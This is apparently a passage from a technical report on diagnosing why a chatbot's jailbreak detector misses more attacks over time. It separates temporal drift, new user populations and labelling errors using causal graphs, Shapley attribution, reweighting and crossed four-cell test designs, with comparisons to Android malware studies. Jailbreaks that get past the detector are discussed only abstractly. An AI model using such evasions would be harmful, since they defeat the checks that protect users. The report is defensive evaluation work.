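| SHIFT | Both periods; about 3,000 to 12,000 records per data set in the case studies | Subgroups above the minimum size in both |

If a group appears only in the new data, the company cannot apply the new mix to the old miss rates, because the new group has no old rate. It can still apply the new rates to the old mix. The new group's misses then count entirely as a change in the mix, even if its members are missed only because they use a technique invented that year. DISDE similarly counts inputs outside the overlap between the old and new data as changed inputs.

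Recording more about each user makes overlap harder to achieve. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, point out that researchers often add variables to make a causal comparison more believable, but each one makes comparable cases harder to find. Overlap is especially difficult with full text. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) reports that irrelevant words can push a classifier's estimated probabilities towards 0 and 1 even when the groups are well balanced on everything that matters. Ordinary importance weights then become extreme. DISDE's weights stay bounded, but its middle term would depend on a small and perhaps unusual set of prompts.

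A tester can check this by averaging 4π(1 − π) over equal numbers of old and new examples. The average is 1 if the data sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. It is 0.90 for the novices and experts. It would be about 0.12 if a classifier were 97% sure which data set each prompt came from.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) defines concept shift in a way that works even if the two data sets have no inputs in common. It uses optimal transport to pair old inputs with new ones, mostly close neighbours, and averages the difference between the labels in each pair. If labels are either harmful or harmless, the difference within a pair is the difference in the probability of "harmful". But without shared inputs, the paired prompts may be different requests. If a question about resetting one's own router is paired with one about resetting a neighbour's,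 the measured shift reflects the difference between the two questions, not a change in the labelling rules.

Even with good overlap, a small remainder takes many attacks to detect. With 1,000 attacks from each period, the 1.3-point remainder in the example has a standard error of about 1 point, so it could easily be due to chance. We would need nearly 5,000 labelled attacks from each period to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero.

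## Dividing a failure among causes with a causal graph

Most of the methods in the previous section divide a failure between two causes, changed inputs and changed outcomes. A tester may suspect more causes, such as new users, a new jailbreak and a new team of annotators. A causal graph can represent each of them separately. It is a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and no loops. The variables with arrows to a given variable are its parents. A variable's mechanism is the rule that sets how likely each of its values is, given the values of its parents.

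*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) used such graphs to explain changes in data, such as a fall in a retailer's average inventory. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) adapted the approach to explain changes in a model's performance, because the size of a change in the data does not show how much it harms performance.

### Switching mechanisms from old to new

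The method of Zhang and colleagues works as follows.

1. Draw the graph and write the distribution of the data as a product of mechanisms, P(v) = ∏ P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ).
2. Choose a set S of mechanisms to switch from their old versions to their new ones, and leave the rest as they were. This defines a hybrid data set that nobody has collected.
3. Estimate the model's average error on the hybrid by reweighting the old examples. Each switched mechanism contributes a factor, its new probability divided by its old one, and an example's weight is the product of these factors.
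4. Repeat this for every possible set. With n mechanisms there are 2ⁿ sets.
5. Average each mechanism's effect over every order in which the mechanisms could be switched.

The weights again come from classifiers that distinguish old data from new. For each mechanism, the first classifier takes the variable and its parents as input, and the second takes only the parents. The mechanism's factor is the first classifier's odds of "new" divided by the second's.

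The average in step 5 is the Shapley value. If V(S) is the change in error after switching the mechanisms in S, the share of mechanism i is

share(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the mechanisms in S come before i.

The formula works for any causes that a tester can switch separately. In the earlier example where both time and users matter, the miss rate rises from 2% to 3% with only the new period, to 4% with only the new users and to 9% with both. The new period adds 1 point if it is switched first and 5 if it is switched second, so its share is the average, 3 points. The new users add 2 or 6 points, so their share is 4. With two causes, this is the same as Kitagawa's average of the two orders.

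### Fair shares and a hidden interaction

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, and a cause that never makes a difference gets nothing. Causes that always add the same amount get equal shares. If a performance measure is the sum of two others, each cause's share is the sum of its shares for those two. Budhathoki and colleagues favor averaging because it keeps the answer from depending on an arbitrary order. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply the Shapley value to business metrics in *Explaining the "Why"*. They want the whole interaction distributed among the causes because they consider an explanation incomplete or misleading otherwise.

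The argument against using these shares is that very different situations can produce the same ones. With two causes, each gets its own effect plus half the interaction, so here the new period gets 1 + 2 = 3 points and the new users get 2 + 2 = 4. Now suppose the miss rate had been 5% with only the new period and 6% with only the new users. There would be no interaction, but the shares would still be 3 and 4. Removing the new users would then lower the miss rate from 9% to 5%, whereas in the original example it would lower it to 3%. A company that saw only the shares would expect a drop of 4 points in both cases.

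With three causes, a cause's share can have the opposite sign from the effect of changing that cause alone. In the temperature experiment described earlier, raising factor K alone lowered the outcome by 8. The Shapley formula still gives K a share of +1.7 in the total increase of 20, because K receives half of its large interaction with temperature. This may be a fair way to divide the total, but the share is a poor guide to K's effect.

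A tester can report both views, since the calculation produces the error for every combination of causes. In the example, the tester can report 1 point for time, 2 for users and 4 for the interaction, then give the split of 3 points for time and 4 for users to anyone who needs one figure per cause. When there are only a few causes, the full set of errors is more useful than either summary.

*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative that requires less computation because it switches each mechanism only once, in causal order. With 10 mechanisms, this takes 9 hybrids, compared with 1,022 for the exact Shapley value. However, it doesn't account for how the effects would differ in another order, and time and users have no natural causal order.

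### One failure, two causal directions

Choosing the right graph matters because the same loss of performance can call for different attributions. Zhang and colleagues show this with a model that predicts Y as φX, where φ is a fixed number, and measure its squared error. In one version, Y causes X: Y varies around a mean of μ₁, X equals Y plus noise, and the mean of Y then moves to μ₂. In the other version, X causes Y, and the mean of X moves. The average error changes by the same amount in both:

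(1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²).

If φ is 0.5 and the mean moves from 0 to 2, the error rises by 1. The whole rise is attributed to the mechanism for Y in one version and to the mechanism for X in the other.

The full data contain slightly more information than the errors do. If Y causes X and the mean of Y moves, P(Y | X) changes as well, so a tester could rule out a change in the distribution of X alone. But the same data would still be consistent with X causing Y and both P(X) and P(Y | X) changing. In a simulation where only one mechanism had changed, Zhang and colleagues found that reversing the arrow in the causal graph made the method divide the loss between two mechanisms.

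For safety labels, the direction of the causal arrow depends on what the label means. If annotators judge the text of a prompt, the prompt determines the label. If "harmful" means that the sender intends harm, the intention shapes the prompt, so the arrow runs from label to prompt. If a tester draws it the other way in this second case, an increase in the number of attackers will look like two changes, one in the prompts and one in how prompts relate to labels.

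### What the method assumes

Zhang and colleagues assume that the tester knows the causal graph and has recorded every variable in it. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues need only one valid causal order of the variables, but that order still has to come from outside knowledge or further assumptions. Both groups assume that the graph's arrows are the same in the old and new data.

The mechanisms also have to be able to change independently. Otherwise, a hybrid with one new mechanism and the rest old may describe a situation that could never occur. This is a serious problem for jailbreak detectors, because attackers respond to defences. If a company bans a category of request and attackers start disguising those requests, the new policy has caused the new prompts, but the method would still give the prompts their own share of the failure without showing this link. Budhathoki and colleagues say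 that they do not consider adversarial changes.

The last assumption is that overlap holds for each mechanism. Anything that can occur under a mechanism's new version must also have been possible under its old version, given the same parents. A jailbreak invented this year violates this assumption.

Quintas-Martinez and colleagues make the estimates less fragile by predicting the outcome on a hybrid with regressions, then correcting the predictions' errors with weighted data. For each mechanism, the answer is right in large samples if either the regression or the weights are right. They also provide standard errors, but neither these nor the correction helps if the graph is wrong.

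### Simulations and hospital data

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with five mechanisms and 20,000 examples in each environment. When they changed one mechanism, the method attributed the whole change in accuracy to that mechanism. When they changed two, one of which involved an input the model hardly used, the method correctly attributed the loss to the other. When they replaced the graph with a list of each variable's overall distribution, the attributions were no longer meaningful.

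In a test on images of handwritten digits, the researchers changed how colour related to the label. One network had learned to rely on colour, and the method assigned its entire loss to that change. A second network, trained to be less sensitive to colour, had almost no loss to assign. An attribution therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

A harder test used artificial face images with nine adjustable attributes, such as smiling and wearing lipstick. The researchers altered between one and six of the nine mechanisms and checked whether the largest shares went to the altered ones. They kept only the trials in which accuracy changed by at least 1 point. The average score was 100% for one altered mechanism, 72% for two, and between 85% and 93% for three to six. If the score is the proportion of altered mechanisms found, picking six of nine at random would give 67% on average, so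 the results for fewer altered mechanisms are more informative.

In their main real-data study, they trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care. They used patients from the Midwestern United States, after removing many of the older ones, and tested the model in the South. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, rose by 0.0366. The method assigned 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data then reduced the gap between the regions by 36.6%. This also worked better than retraining on the few Southern records available.

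This is encouraging because the researchers had introduced the age difference themselves, and the repair suggested by the method worked. But they had only 250 Southern patients, and their simulations suggest that the method needs far more data. The table shows the typical error in each share for a problem with two mechanisms, calculated from the published mean squared errors.

| Examples | Error in the share of P(X), true value −0.064 | Error in the share of P(Y \| X), true value 0.169 |
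|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 50,000 | 0.02 or less | 0.04 |

With 5,000 examples, the typical error in the larger share is still about as large as the share itself. Sampling noise also gives non-zero shares to mechanisms that have not changed. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore test whether each variable depends on the old-or-new indicator once its parents are known, and set a mechanism's share to zero if the test finds no dependence.

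*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a problem closer to disputed safety labels. Its models outlined multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans of 53 patients, using labels from seven annotators. When a model was trained on one annotator's labels and tested on another's, the method assigned a 7.4% loss to annotation and 1.6% to the images. When the test scans came from a different centre, it assigned 2.6% to annotation and 6.5% to the images.

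The intended cause received the larger share each time, but the spread around every average was larger than the average. The researchers suggest that the leftover 1.6% arose because annotators labelled different cases or their habits changed over time.

### A graph for a safety detector

For a jailbreak detector, a simple graph might be

user type → prompt → true label → recorded label,

with another arrow from the prompt to the recorded label, because annotators find some prompts harder to judge. The true label is the correct answer under the company's policy, and the recorded label is what the annotator entered. If u, x, y and r stand for the four variables, the distribution is

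P(u) · P(x | u) · P(y | x) · P(r | x, y).

| Mechanism | What it describes | An event that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| P(u) | The mix of users | The company launches in Brazil |
| P(x \| u) | What each type of user writes | Someone posts a new jailbreak |
| P(y \| x) | The policy | The company bans candidate recommendations |
| P(r \| x, y) | Annotators' mistakes | A new contractor takes over labelling |

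The method divides the difference between the old and new data among the mechanisms in the four rows. Neither "time" nor "population" is one of these mechanisms. Several mechanisms can change at the same time. For example, if a company releases a free version, revises its policy and hires a new contractor in March, all four may change that month.

Suppose the users and the policy stay the same, but a new jailbreak appears just as a new contractor starts labeling prompts. The jailbreak raises the true miss rate from 2% to 5%. For every 1,000 real attacks, the contractor mislabels 40 harmless prompts as attacks. The detector correctly lets these prompts through, but the test counts them as misses.

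| | Old contractor | New contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompts | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| New prompts | 5.0% | 8.7% |

The measured rate rises by about 6.7 points. The Shapley value attributes 2.9 points to the prompts and 3.7 to how the labels were recorded, so more than half of the apparent failure comes from the labels. Calling the whole rise temporal drift would hide this, although it would be correct by definition, since only the date distinguishes the two tests.

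Population shift can also change several mechanisms. If "user type" means only novice or expert, launching in Brazil may change both the mix of types and what novices write. To attribute changes in the mechanisms to time or population, a tester needs data in which one of the two changes while the other stays fixed.

Most data sets contain only the recorded label, so the graph's last two mechanisms merge, and the effect of a new policy can't be distinguished from that of a careless contractor. Having experts relabel a sample from each period would help separate them. A miss rate is an average over attacks only, whereas Zhang and colleagues average over all examples, so for each hybrid the tester would have to estimate the share of prompts that are missed attacks and divide it by the share that are attacks.

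The prompt itself may be the hardest part. In the face experiment, Zhang and colleagues left the mechanism for the image out of the list of possible causes, partly because images have so many dimensions. Text has the same problem, so a tester would probably replace the prompt with a few features, such as topic, length and technique. Those features would miss some of what changed.

### When a result carries over to a new population

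So far, the tester has had results from both populations, but a company about to enter a new market has them from only one. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) worked out in *External Validity* when a finding from one population can be carried over to another. They use a selection diagram, which is a causal graph with extra square nodes. A square pointing to a variable means that its mechanism may differ between the populations. If no square points to a variable, the researcher is assuming that its mechanism is the same in both.

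Their main example is a treatment tested in Los Angeles and planned for New York, where people are older. If the cities differ only in age, a researcher can take the effect in each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by New York's ages:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z).

Here do(x) means that an experimenter sets the treatment to x, z is age, and the star marks New York. Suppose researchers had recorded language skill, which does not affect the outcome, instead of age. The Los Angeles result carries over without adjustment if New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos but learn the language earlier, but not if the difference in skill reflects a difference in age. Because nobody recorded age, researchers cannot tell from the data which case applies.

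A detector could face the same ambiguity. In another invented example, the detector misses 8% of attacks written in polished prose and 3% of the rest. The polish itself doesn't affect detection, but skilled attackers tend to write well. The share of polished attacks then rises from 20% to 60%. If this happened because attackers became more skilled, the overall miss rate should rise from 4% to 6%, as weighting by the new share predicts. If they only started using a grammar checker, it should stay at 4%.

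Pearl and Bareinboim give a general criterion for when a causal effect carries over to a new population. It uses the do-calculus, a set of rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). The effect carries over if these rules can turn it into a formula in which the square nodes appear only in terms without do(x). The researcher can estimate those terms by observing the new population and take the rest from the original experiment. Bareinboim and Pearl had already proved in 2012 that if no such formula exists, the effect cannot be carried over without further assumptions.

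The calculation is usually simpler for a fixed detector, because the tester can run the detector on any stored prompt. In the previous section's example of novices and experts, a square pointing only to user type would justify applying the new user mix to the old miss rates, which gave a predicted miss rate of 6.0%. The real rate was 7.5%. If the diagram had also had a square pointing to the prompt, the company would have known not to rely on the prediction. If squares point to every variable, none of the old results can be reused, and the company has to collect new labels.

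### Causes missing from the graph

A hidden confounder is an unrecorded variable that affects both the inputs and the outcome. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, point out that a change in one can produce label shift, covariate shift and concept shift together. In the router-password example from the opening section, an unrecorded change in the mix of hobbyists and technicians could alter both the prompts and their relation to harm. The method would then split the effect of that one change between two mechanisms. It would also evaluate combinations that no mix of hobbyists and technicians could produce, such as the new prompts with the old relation to harm.

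Reddy and colleagues found that adding recorded variables related to the hidden one improved predictions in new environments. For a chatbot, these could be country, language and account type. They measured prediction, so their experiments do not show how much such variables would correct an attribution.

Quintas-Martinez and colleagues are concerned about hidden variables that differ between the two samples and affect both the explanatory variables and the outcome. Omitting a variable that affects only the outcome, such as how tired annotators are, adds its effect to the outcome mechanism's share but doesn't distort the other shares.

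Two studies of the pay gap between American men and women divided it very differently using the same causal graph, in which education affects occupation and both affect income. Budhathoki and colleagues analysed 1994 census records of who earned more than $50,000 a year. Almost the whole gap came from the different occupations of men and women with the same education. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues analysed hourly wages in 2015, when the gap was $7.91 an hour. Women's education narrowed the gap, their occupations widened it by slightly more, and most of it was between men and women with the same education and occupation.

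The studies differ in year, measure of income, sample and estimation method, so the results need not contradict each other. But a reader who saw only one could easily mistake its division of the pay gap for a general fact. The unexplained part in the later study may reflect discrimination, work experience or anything else outside the graph.

### Maps of whole systems and work on language models

The graphs above describe users and labels, but a failure can also start in the software. In *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, who also ran the music-streaming experiments, proposed drawing the software together with users and labels in one set of linked graphs. An overview shows how data pass between subsystems, a detailed graph shows the steps and settings inside each one, and another shows the outside world.

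Suppose a chatbot's detector suddenly flags far more prompts. Engineers would use the overview to see whether the change began in the logging service, the detector or the blocking rules. If it began in the logging service, they would open that service's graph and look for a changed setting or failed job. If they found none, they would check whether a change in users explained the increase. If no known outside factor explained it, they would answer "cannot determine", because an undetected fault or an unrecorded cause could be responsible.

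The proposal has no experimental evaluation yet. It also needs records that trace each observation from the original data to the final decision, and current tools mostly do not provide them. In their later work on pipeline faults, Leest and colleagues add that such records can locate a faulty component but do not show how much it hurt the model.

As of December 2026, published attempts to use causal graphs to divide a language model's safety failures among causes are hard to find. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) addresses a related problem. It estimates how a system would score with a new population by combining human ratings from one population with a model's predicted ratings for both, correcting for differences between the populations and for raters who drop out. It does not divide the change in score among causes. *ShapShift* (2026) does divide a change, by switching the probabilities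 of a decision tree's branches from old to new, but it explains a shift in a model's predictions. Failures can increase without such a shift, since a jailbreak detector could flag exactly as many prompts as before and still miss more attacks.

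## Designing a test that separates time from population

The methods in the last two sections divide a failure between time and population after the data are collected, and they need assumptions wherever a combination of period and users is missing. A tester who can still choose what to collect can use a crossed design, which includes data for every combination. Malware researchers have solved part of this problem with strict rules for comparing periods, and their results show what can go wrong when a test ignores the population.

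### Rules for dates in malware testing

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three rules for testing classifiers that sort Android apps into malicious and harmless ones.

1. Every app in the training data must be older than every app in the test data.
2. Within each test period, the malicious and harmless apps must come from the same dates.
3. The test must contain a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10% for Android.

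Many earlier studies split their apps at random, so their classifiers trained on apps from the test period, often including close relatives of the test malware. The table compares F1 scores on random splits with scores for classifiers trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from later years. The longer data set comes from the extended study by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), also called *TESSERACT*.

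| Classifier | Apps | Random split | Trained on 2014, tested later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 129,728 from 2014–2016 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 129,728 from 2014–2016 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Drebin | 259,230 from 2014–2018 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| DeepDrebin | 259,230 from 2014–2018 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Malware made up 10% of the apps throughout, so the class ratio can't explain these drops. The ratio can affect scores in tests where it varies. With 90% malware in both training and test data, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 on random splits. Tegegn and Rubin (2026), in *The Illusion of Success*, found that reducing malware from 50% to 10% of the test apps lowered F1 by 19.7% on average, even though the classifiers still caught the same share of it.

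A test can follow all three rules and still leave the population uncontrolled. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT*, compared two data sets that follow the rules and cover the same years. Five classifiers all did better on the same data set, with Drebin averaging 0.86 on that one and 0.70 on the other. The data sets differ in several ways, including the app stores they drew from, which serve different regions and users. The table shows Drebin's F1 in a separate experiment where the researchers varied the store.

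| Test apps | Trained on Google Play | Trained on other stores |
|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 0.776 | 0.415 |
| Other stores | 0.265 | 0.658 |

Each row uses one set of test apps, so the gap within a row isn't due to harder apps. Chow and colleagues had too few apps to split this experiment by date as well, so the results don't show whether time and store interact.

Mixing sources can also hide drift. Tegegn and Rubin trained malware classifiers on two years of apps and tested them on the next two, for periods between 2011 and 2023. When all the apps came from Google Play, the share of malware they caught fell by an average of 12.9 points from the first test year to the second. When the malware came from a separate repository, it fell by only 2.2 points. The classifiers had probably learned to tell the sources apart, which worked equally well in both years.

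The longest recent test is *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), with 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. One classifier trained on apps from 2013 had an F1 of 91.6 on apps from 2014, 40.3 on apps from 2016–2017 and 35.7 on apps from 2018–2025. Its AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold or on the share of malware, fell from 98.4 to 82.3 and then rose to 84.0 over the same periods. The second fall in F1 therefore probably reflects an outdated threshold or a different share of malware, not a weaker ability to rank apps. Kamol and colleagues also found that harmless apps had changed more than malicious ones. Both findings are reasons to check the threshold separately in each cell of a jailbreak test.

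### Building the four cells

In the invented example from earlier, a detector's miss rate rose from 2% to 9%. Suppose its old users were mostly consumers and its new users are mostly businesses. A few businesses already had accounts in the old period, so all four cells exist. The developer could then proceed as follows.

1. Choose two periods that both begin after the detector's training data end. If the old period overlapped with training, the detector would have seen some of the old attacks, and the old miss rate would be too low.
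2. Sort accounts into groups by information from sign-up, such as account type.
3. Fix the detector, any chatbot whose activations it reads, the written labelling rules and the grader (the person or model that decides whether an attack worked). Run all four cells through the same software.
4. Sample prompts from each cell, with the same mix of topics in every cell.
5. Remove dates and account details, shuffle the four cells together, and give every annotator some prompts from each.
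6. Set the threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in each cell. Repeat the test with one threshold for all cells.
7. Report all four miss rates with the number of attacks behind each, then the single effects and the interaction.

The third step matters because a change in method can easily outweigh the effect being measured. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, describes careful studies that rank the same kinds of intrusion detector in contradictory orders, and attributes this mainly to differences in study design.

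Sampling is hard because attacks are rare. If 100 prompts in a million are attacks, finding 1,690 of them by random sampling means labelling about 17 million prompts. Labelling only the prompts the detector flagged would take much less work, but the measured miss rate would be zero because the sample would exclude every attack the detector missed. A compromise is to label most of the prompts that any of several different detectors flags, plus a random one in 1,000 of the rest. Each attack found in that random sample then has to count as 1,000 attacks, so a few of them can make the miss rate very uncertain.

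The match in the fourth step should cover what people ask for, such as malware or drug recipes, but not how they disguise it, because new disguises are part of the drift the test is meant to measure. A second analysis can include only disguises that occur in both periods. *AndroTruth* (2025) used a similar restriction when testing classifiers that identify an app's malware family. It included only families that were also in the training data, and the classifiers still did much worse on later apps than on a random split, so new families can't explain the whole loss.

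Shuffling doesn't hide the period completely, because a prompt may mention a product released last month. The developer can ask annotators to guess the period of some prompts. If they often guess correctly, a second team can label versions of the prompts without the names that reveal the period.

The choice of date can affect the result. Chow and colleagues ordered the same apps first by the date in the app file and then by the date a repository collected them. All five classifiers looked fairly stable with the first date and declined more with the second. For logged prompts, the natural choice is the date the user sent the prompt. For attacks copied from a website, the posting date may be much later than the first use.

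Finally, one pair of periods may be unusual. When Chow and colleagues trained DeepDrebin on data from 2014, 2015, 2016 and 2017 in turn and tested it each time on the following year, its average F1 was 0.66, 0.72, 0.52 and 0.82. A developer who tested only one of these pairs could have reached a very different conclusion about drift depending on the pair. Repeating the four-cell test on several pairs of periods would show how much the effect of time varies.

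### How many attacks each cell needs

For independent attacks, a miss rate p measured on n attacks has variance p(1 − p)/n. The interaction adds two of the miss rates and subtracts the other two, but the variances all add up:

variance of interaction = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃) + p₄(1 − p₄)] / n.

| Cell | Miss rate p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Old period, old users | 0.02 | 0.0196 |
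| New period, old users | 0.03 | 0.0291 |
| Old period, new users | 0.04 | 0.0384 |
| New period, new users | 0.09 | 0.0819 |
| Sum | | 0.1690 |

To get a standard error of one percentage point, which is a variance of 0.01² = 0.0001, the developer needs n = 0.1690 / 0.0001 = 1,690 attacks per cell, or 6,760 in total. The 4-point interaction would then have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 6 points. About 830 attacks per cell would give an 80% chance of distinguishing the interaction from zero.

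Detecting small single effects reliably takes more than 1,690 attacks per cell. At that sample size, the 1-point effect of the new period among old users has a standard error of √((0.0196 + 0.0291) / 1,690), or 0.54 points, and its confidence interval runs from about 0 to 2 points. An 80% chance of detecting this effect would require about 3,800 attacks in each of the two cells.

The smallest cell limits the test's precision. If the logs contain only 200 attacks by businesses in the old period, that cell alone contributes a standard error of 1.4 points, and the interaction's standard error can't fall below that, however many attacks the other three cells contain.

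These figures also treat the thresholds as exact. With 2,000 harmless prompts in a cell, the 20 highest scores determine the 1% threshold, and the true false positive rate could easily be 0.6% or 1.4%. With 10,000, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

### Attacks copied from one template

The calculation assumes that each attack is a separate test of the detector. Copies of one template are not, because a detector that misses one copy will probably miss the others. If every template has m copies and ρ is the correlation between the results for two copies, the variance grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

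design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose the 1,690 attacks in each cell come from 169 templates with ten copies each, and ρ, the correlation between copies of the same template, is 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the attacks provide as much information as about 307 independent ones. The interaction's standard error rises from 1 point to 2.3, and an interaction of 4 points could be due to chance. The problem would be worse in JailbreaksOverTime, where each exploit appears about 40 times.

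The tester can find the clusters by removing the harmful request from each attack and grouping attacks whose remaining text shares long passages. Someone should check a sample by hand, since a paraphrased template may share few exact words with the original. Attacks from the same account should also go in one cluster.

The tester can then estimate the standard error by resampling whole clusters. Each round draws clusters at random with replacement, keeps all the attacks in each, and recalculates the four miss rates and the interaction. The standard deviation of the interaction over a thousand rounds is the estimated standard error. If a template occurs in several cells, its copies should stay together in the resampling, because the effect of a template that the detector misses everywhere partly cancels out of the comparison.

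Limiting each template to a few copies would make the result more stable, but it would change what the test measures. The full sample measures the share of attack traffic that gets through, so popular templates should count for more. With only one copy per template, the test would instead measure the share of templates that get through.

An old-period attack can satisfy the first TESSERACT rule by postdating the training data and still use a template from that data. Pendlebury and colleagues point out a similar effect in malware, where one member of a family in the training data may help a classifier recognise many others in the test. If templates from the training data were more common in the old period, the miss rate would rise as they fell out of use. The tester can report results separately for attacks with familiar and unfamiliar templates.

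### Adding domain

Adding domain as a third axis doubles the number of cells to eight, but the number of attacks need not double. With 845 attacks per cell, the total is still 6,760, and the interaction between time and users, averaged over the two domains, has a standard error of 1 point if the miss rates are the same in both domains. Measuring how much that interaction differs between domains (the three-way interaction) with a standard error of 1 point would take four times as many attacks, 3,380 per cell or 27,040 in total.

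The half-size design mentioned earlier, called a half-fraction, needs only these four cells.

| Cell tested | Period | Domain | Users | Domain and users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New period only | New | Old | Old | Match |
| New domain only | Old | New | Old | Differ |
| New users only | Old | Old | New | Differ |
| All new | New | New | New | Match |

In these four cells, the period is new exactly when domain and users are both old or both new, so comparing new periods with old ones is the same calculation as measuring the interaction between domain and users. The other two axes have the same problem.

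| Single effect | Interaction mixed with it |
|---|---|
| Time | Domain and users |
| Domain | Time and users |
| Users | Time and domain |

Suppose the miss rate is 2% everywhere except on business documents from new users, where it is 8% in both periods. The half-fraction gives 2% in three cells and 8% in the all-new cell. The estimated effect of time is (2 + 8)/2 − (2 + 2)/2 = 3 percentage points, although time has no effect.

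Testing the other four cells would correct this. In those cells, the same calculation gives −3 points for time, and the two estimates average zero. A tester can therefore start with one half and add the other if the results suggest an interaction. The all-old and all-new cells, which a developer is most likely to have already, belong to different halves, so a tester who runs only one half can reuse only one of them.

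A half-fraction suits a first search among many possible causes, when the tester expects interactions to be small. It is a poor choice if the main question is whether time and users interact, because it can't separate that interaction from the effect of domain.

### When a cell cannot be filled

If no businesses used the chatbot in the old period, we can still use the other three cells to split the 7-point rise one way, into 1 point for the new period and 6 for the new users, but we can't estimate the interaction.

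A tester can better estimate the effect of time by following the same accounts through both periods, which rules out the arrival of different people as a cause. This method assumes that an extra year of experience doesn't change how people attack, or that the tester can measure that effect separately. It also assumes that the people who leave resemble those who stay, which is doubtful for attackers, because companies ban the ones they catch.

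A detector might face 500 crude attackers, whose attacks it misses 1% of the time, and 500 subtle ones, whose attacks it misses 19% of the time. If all are equally active, it misses 10% of attacks overall. If bans then remove 400 crude attackers and 200 subtle ones, the miss rate rises to 14.5%, even though nobody's attacks have changed. A tester can limit this error by comparing only the accounts that were active in both periods, but this leaves out most of the attackers whom the company caught.

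Launching in different regions at different times can separate experience from the calendar date. Suppose a company opens its service in one region in 2025 and in another in 2026, and measures these miss rates (invented for illustration).

| Region | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened in 2025 | 4% (first-year users) | 7% (second-year users) |
| Opened in 2026 | No users | 6% (first-year users) |

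The miss rate among first-year users was 2 points higher in 2026 than in 2025, and this difference estimates the effect of the date. In 2026, the rate was 1 point higher among second-year users than among first-year users, and this difference estimates the effect of experience. Together, the two estimates account for the 3-point rise in the first region.

This test works only if users in the two regions would have had the same miss rate at the same date and with the same experience. That is unlikely with only two regions, especially if the company launched first where it expected less abuse. It is more likely with many regions and a random launch order. The test also assumes that few people in the waiting region already had access, for instance through a VPN.

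The reweighting described earlier can use old users' attacks from the old period to predict the miss rate new users would have had then. This assumes that new and old users with the same recorded characteristics, such as country, language and topic, would have had the same miss rate in that period.

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) tested a related method on US census data. They compared a model's performance in each racial or ethnic group with its performance in the whole population, weighted to resemble that group. Recorded characteristics explained much of the difference between groups for a model that predicted income, but generally not for one that predicted public health insurance. A tester should therefore check the method on existing cells before relying on it for a missing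 one.

Reweighting is safer when every cell has data but the topics differ. Suppose the detector misses 3% of attacks in chats and 10% of those in documents, whoever writes them. If documents make up 20% of old users' attacks and 70% of new users', the overall miss rates are 4.4% and 7.9%. Weighted to an equal mix of chats and documents, both rates are 6.5%, so the difference in mix explains the whole gap. Pfohl and colleagues warn that such a result can mislead if the recorded variables almost identify the group, because adjusting for them can then seem to explain a difference whatever its real cause.

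If none of these assumptions is believable, the tester can report bounds. Let x be the unmeasured miss rate, in percent. The interaction is 9 − 3 − x + 2 = 8 − x. With no assumptions, x could be anything from 0 to 100, so the bounds are too wide to be useful. If new users would have been no easier to screen than old users in the old period, x is at least 2. If new users' attacks have not become easier to catch since then, x is at most 9. Under both assumptions, the interaction lies between −1 and 6 points.

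The company could narrow that range by paying people from the new user group to write 500 attacks using only techniques known in the old period. If the detector missed 4% of them, x would probably lie between 2.3 and 5.7. The interaction would probably lie in the same range, ignoring sampling error in the other three cells. This assumes that the hired writers attack much as the new users would have in the old period.

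## How the cause should change a deployment decision

A test to separate temporal drift from population shift is worth running only if its result could change what the company does next. The table lists the usual response to each diagnosis and what the company would waste if the diagnosis were wrong.

| Diagnosis | Response | Waste if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal drift | Test and retrain more often | Regular spending on fresh data that leave out the new groups |
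| Population shift | Limit access, launch in stages, collect data from the new groups | Lost customers, while old users' attacks still get through |
| Domain shift | Limit what people can use the system for | Useful features switched off |
| Interaction of time and users | Retest the combination and put an end date on each group's clearance | Extra tests of groups whose results would have held |
| Measurement fault | Repair the labels, logs or software | Weeks of repairs while real attacks get through |

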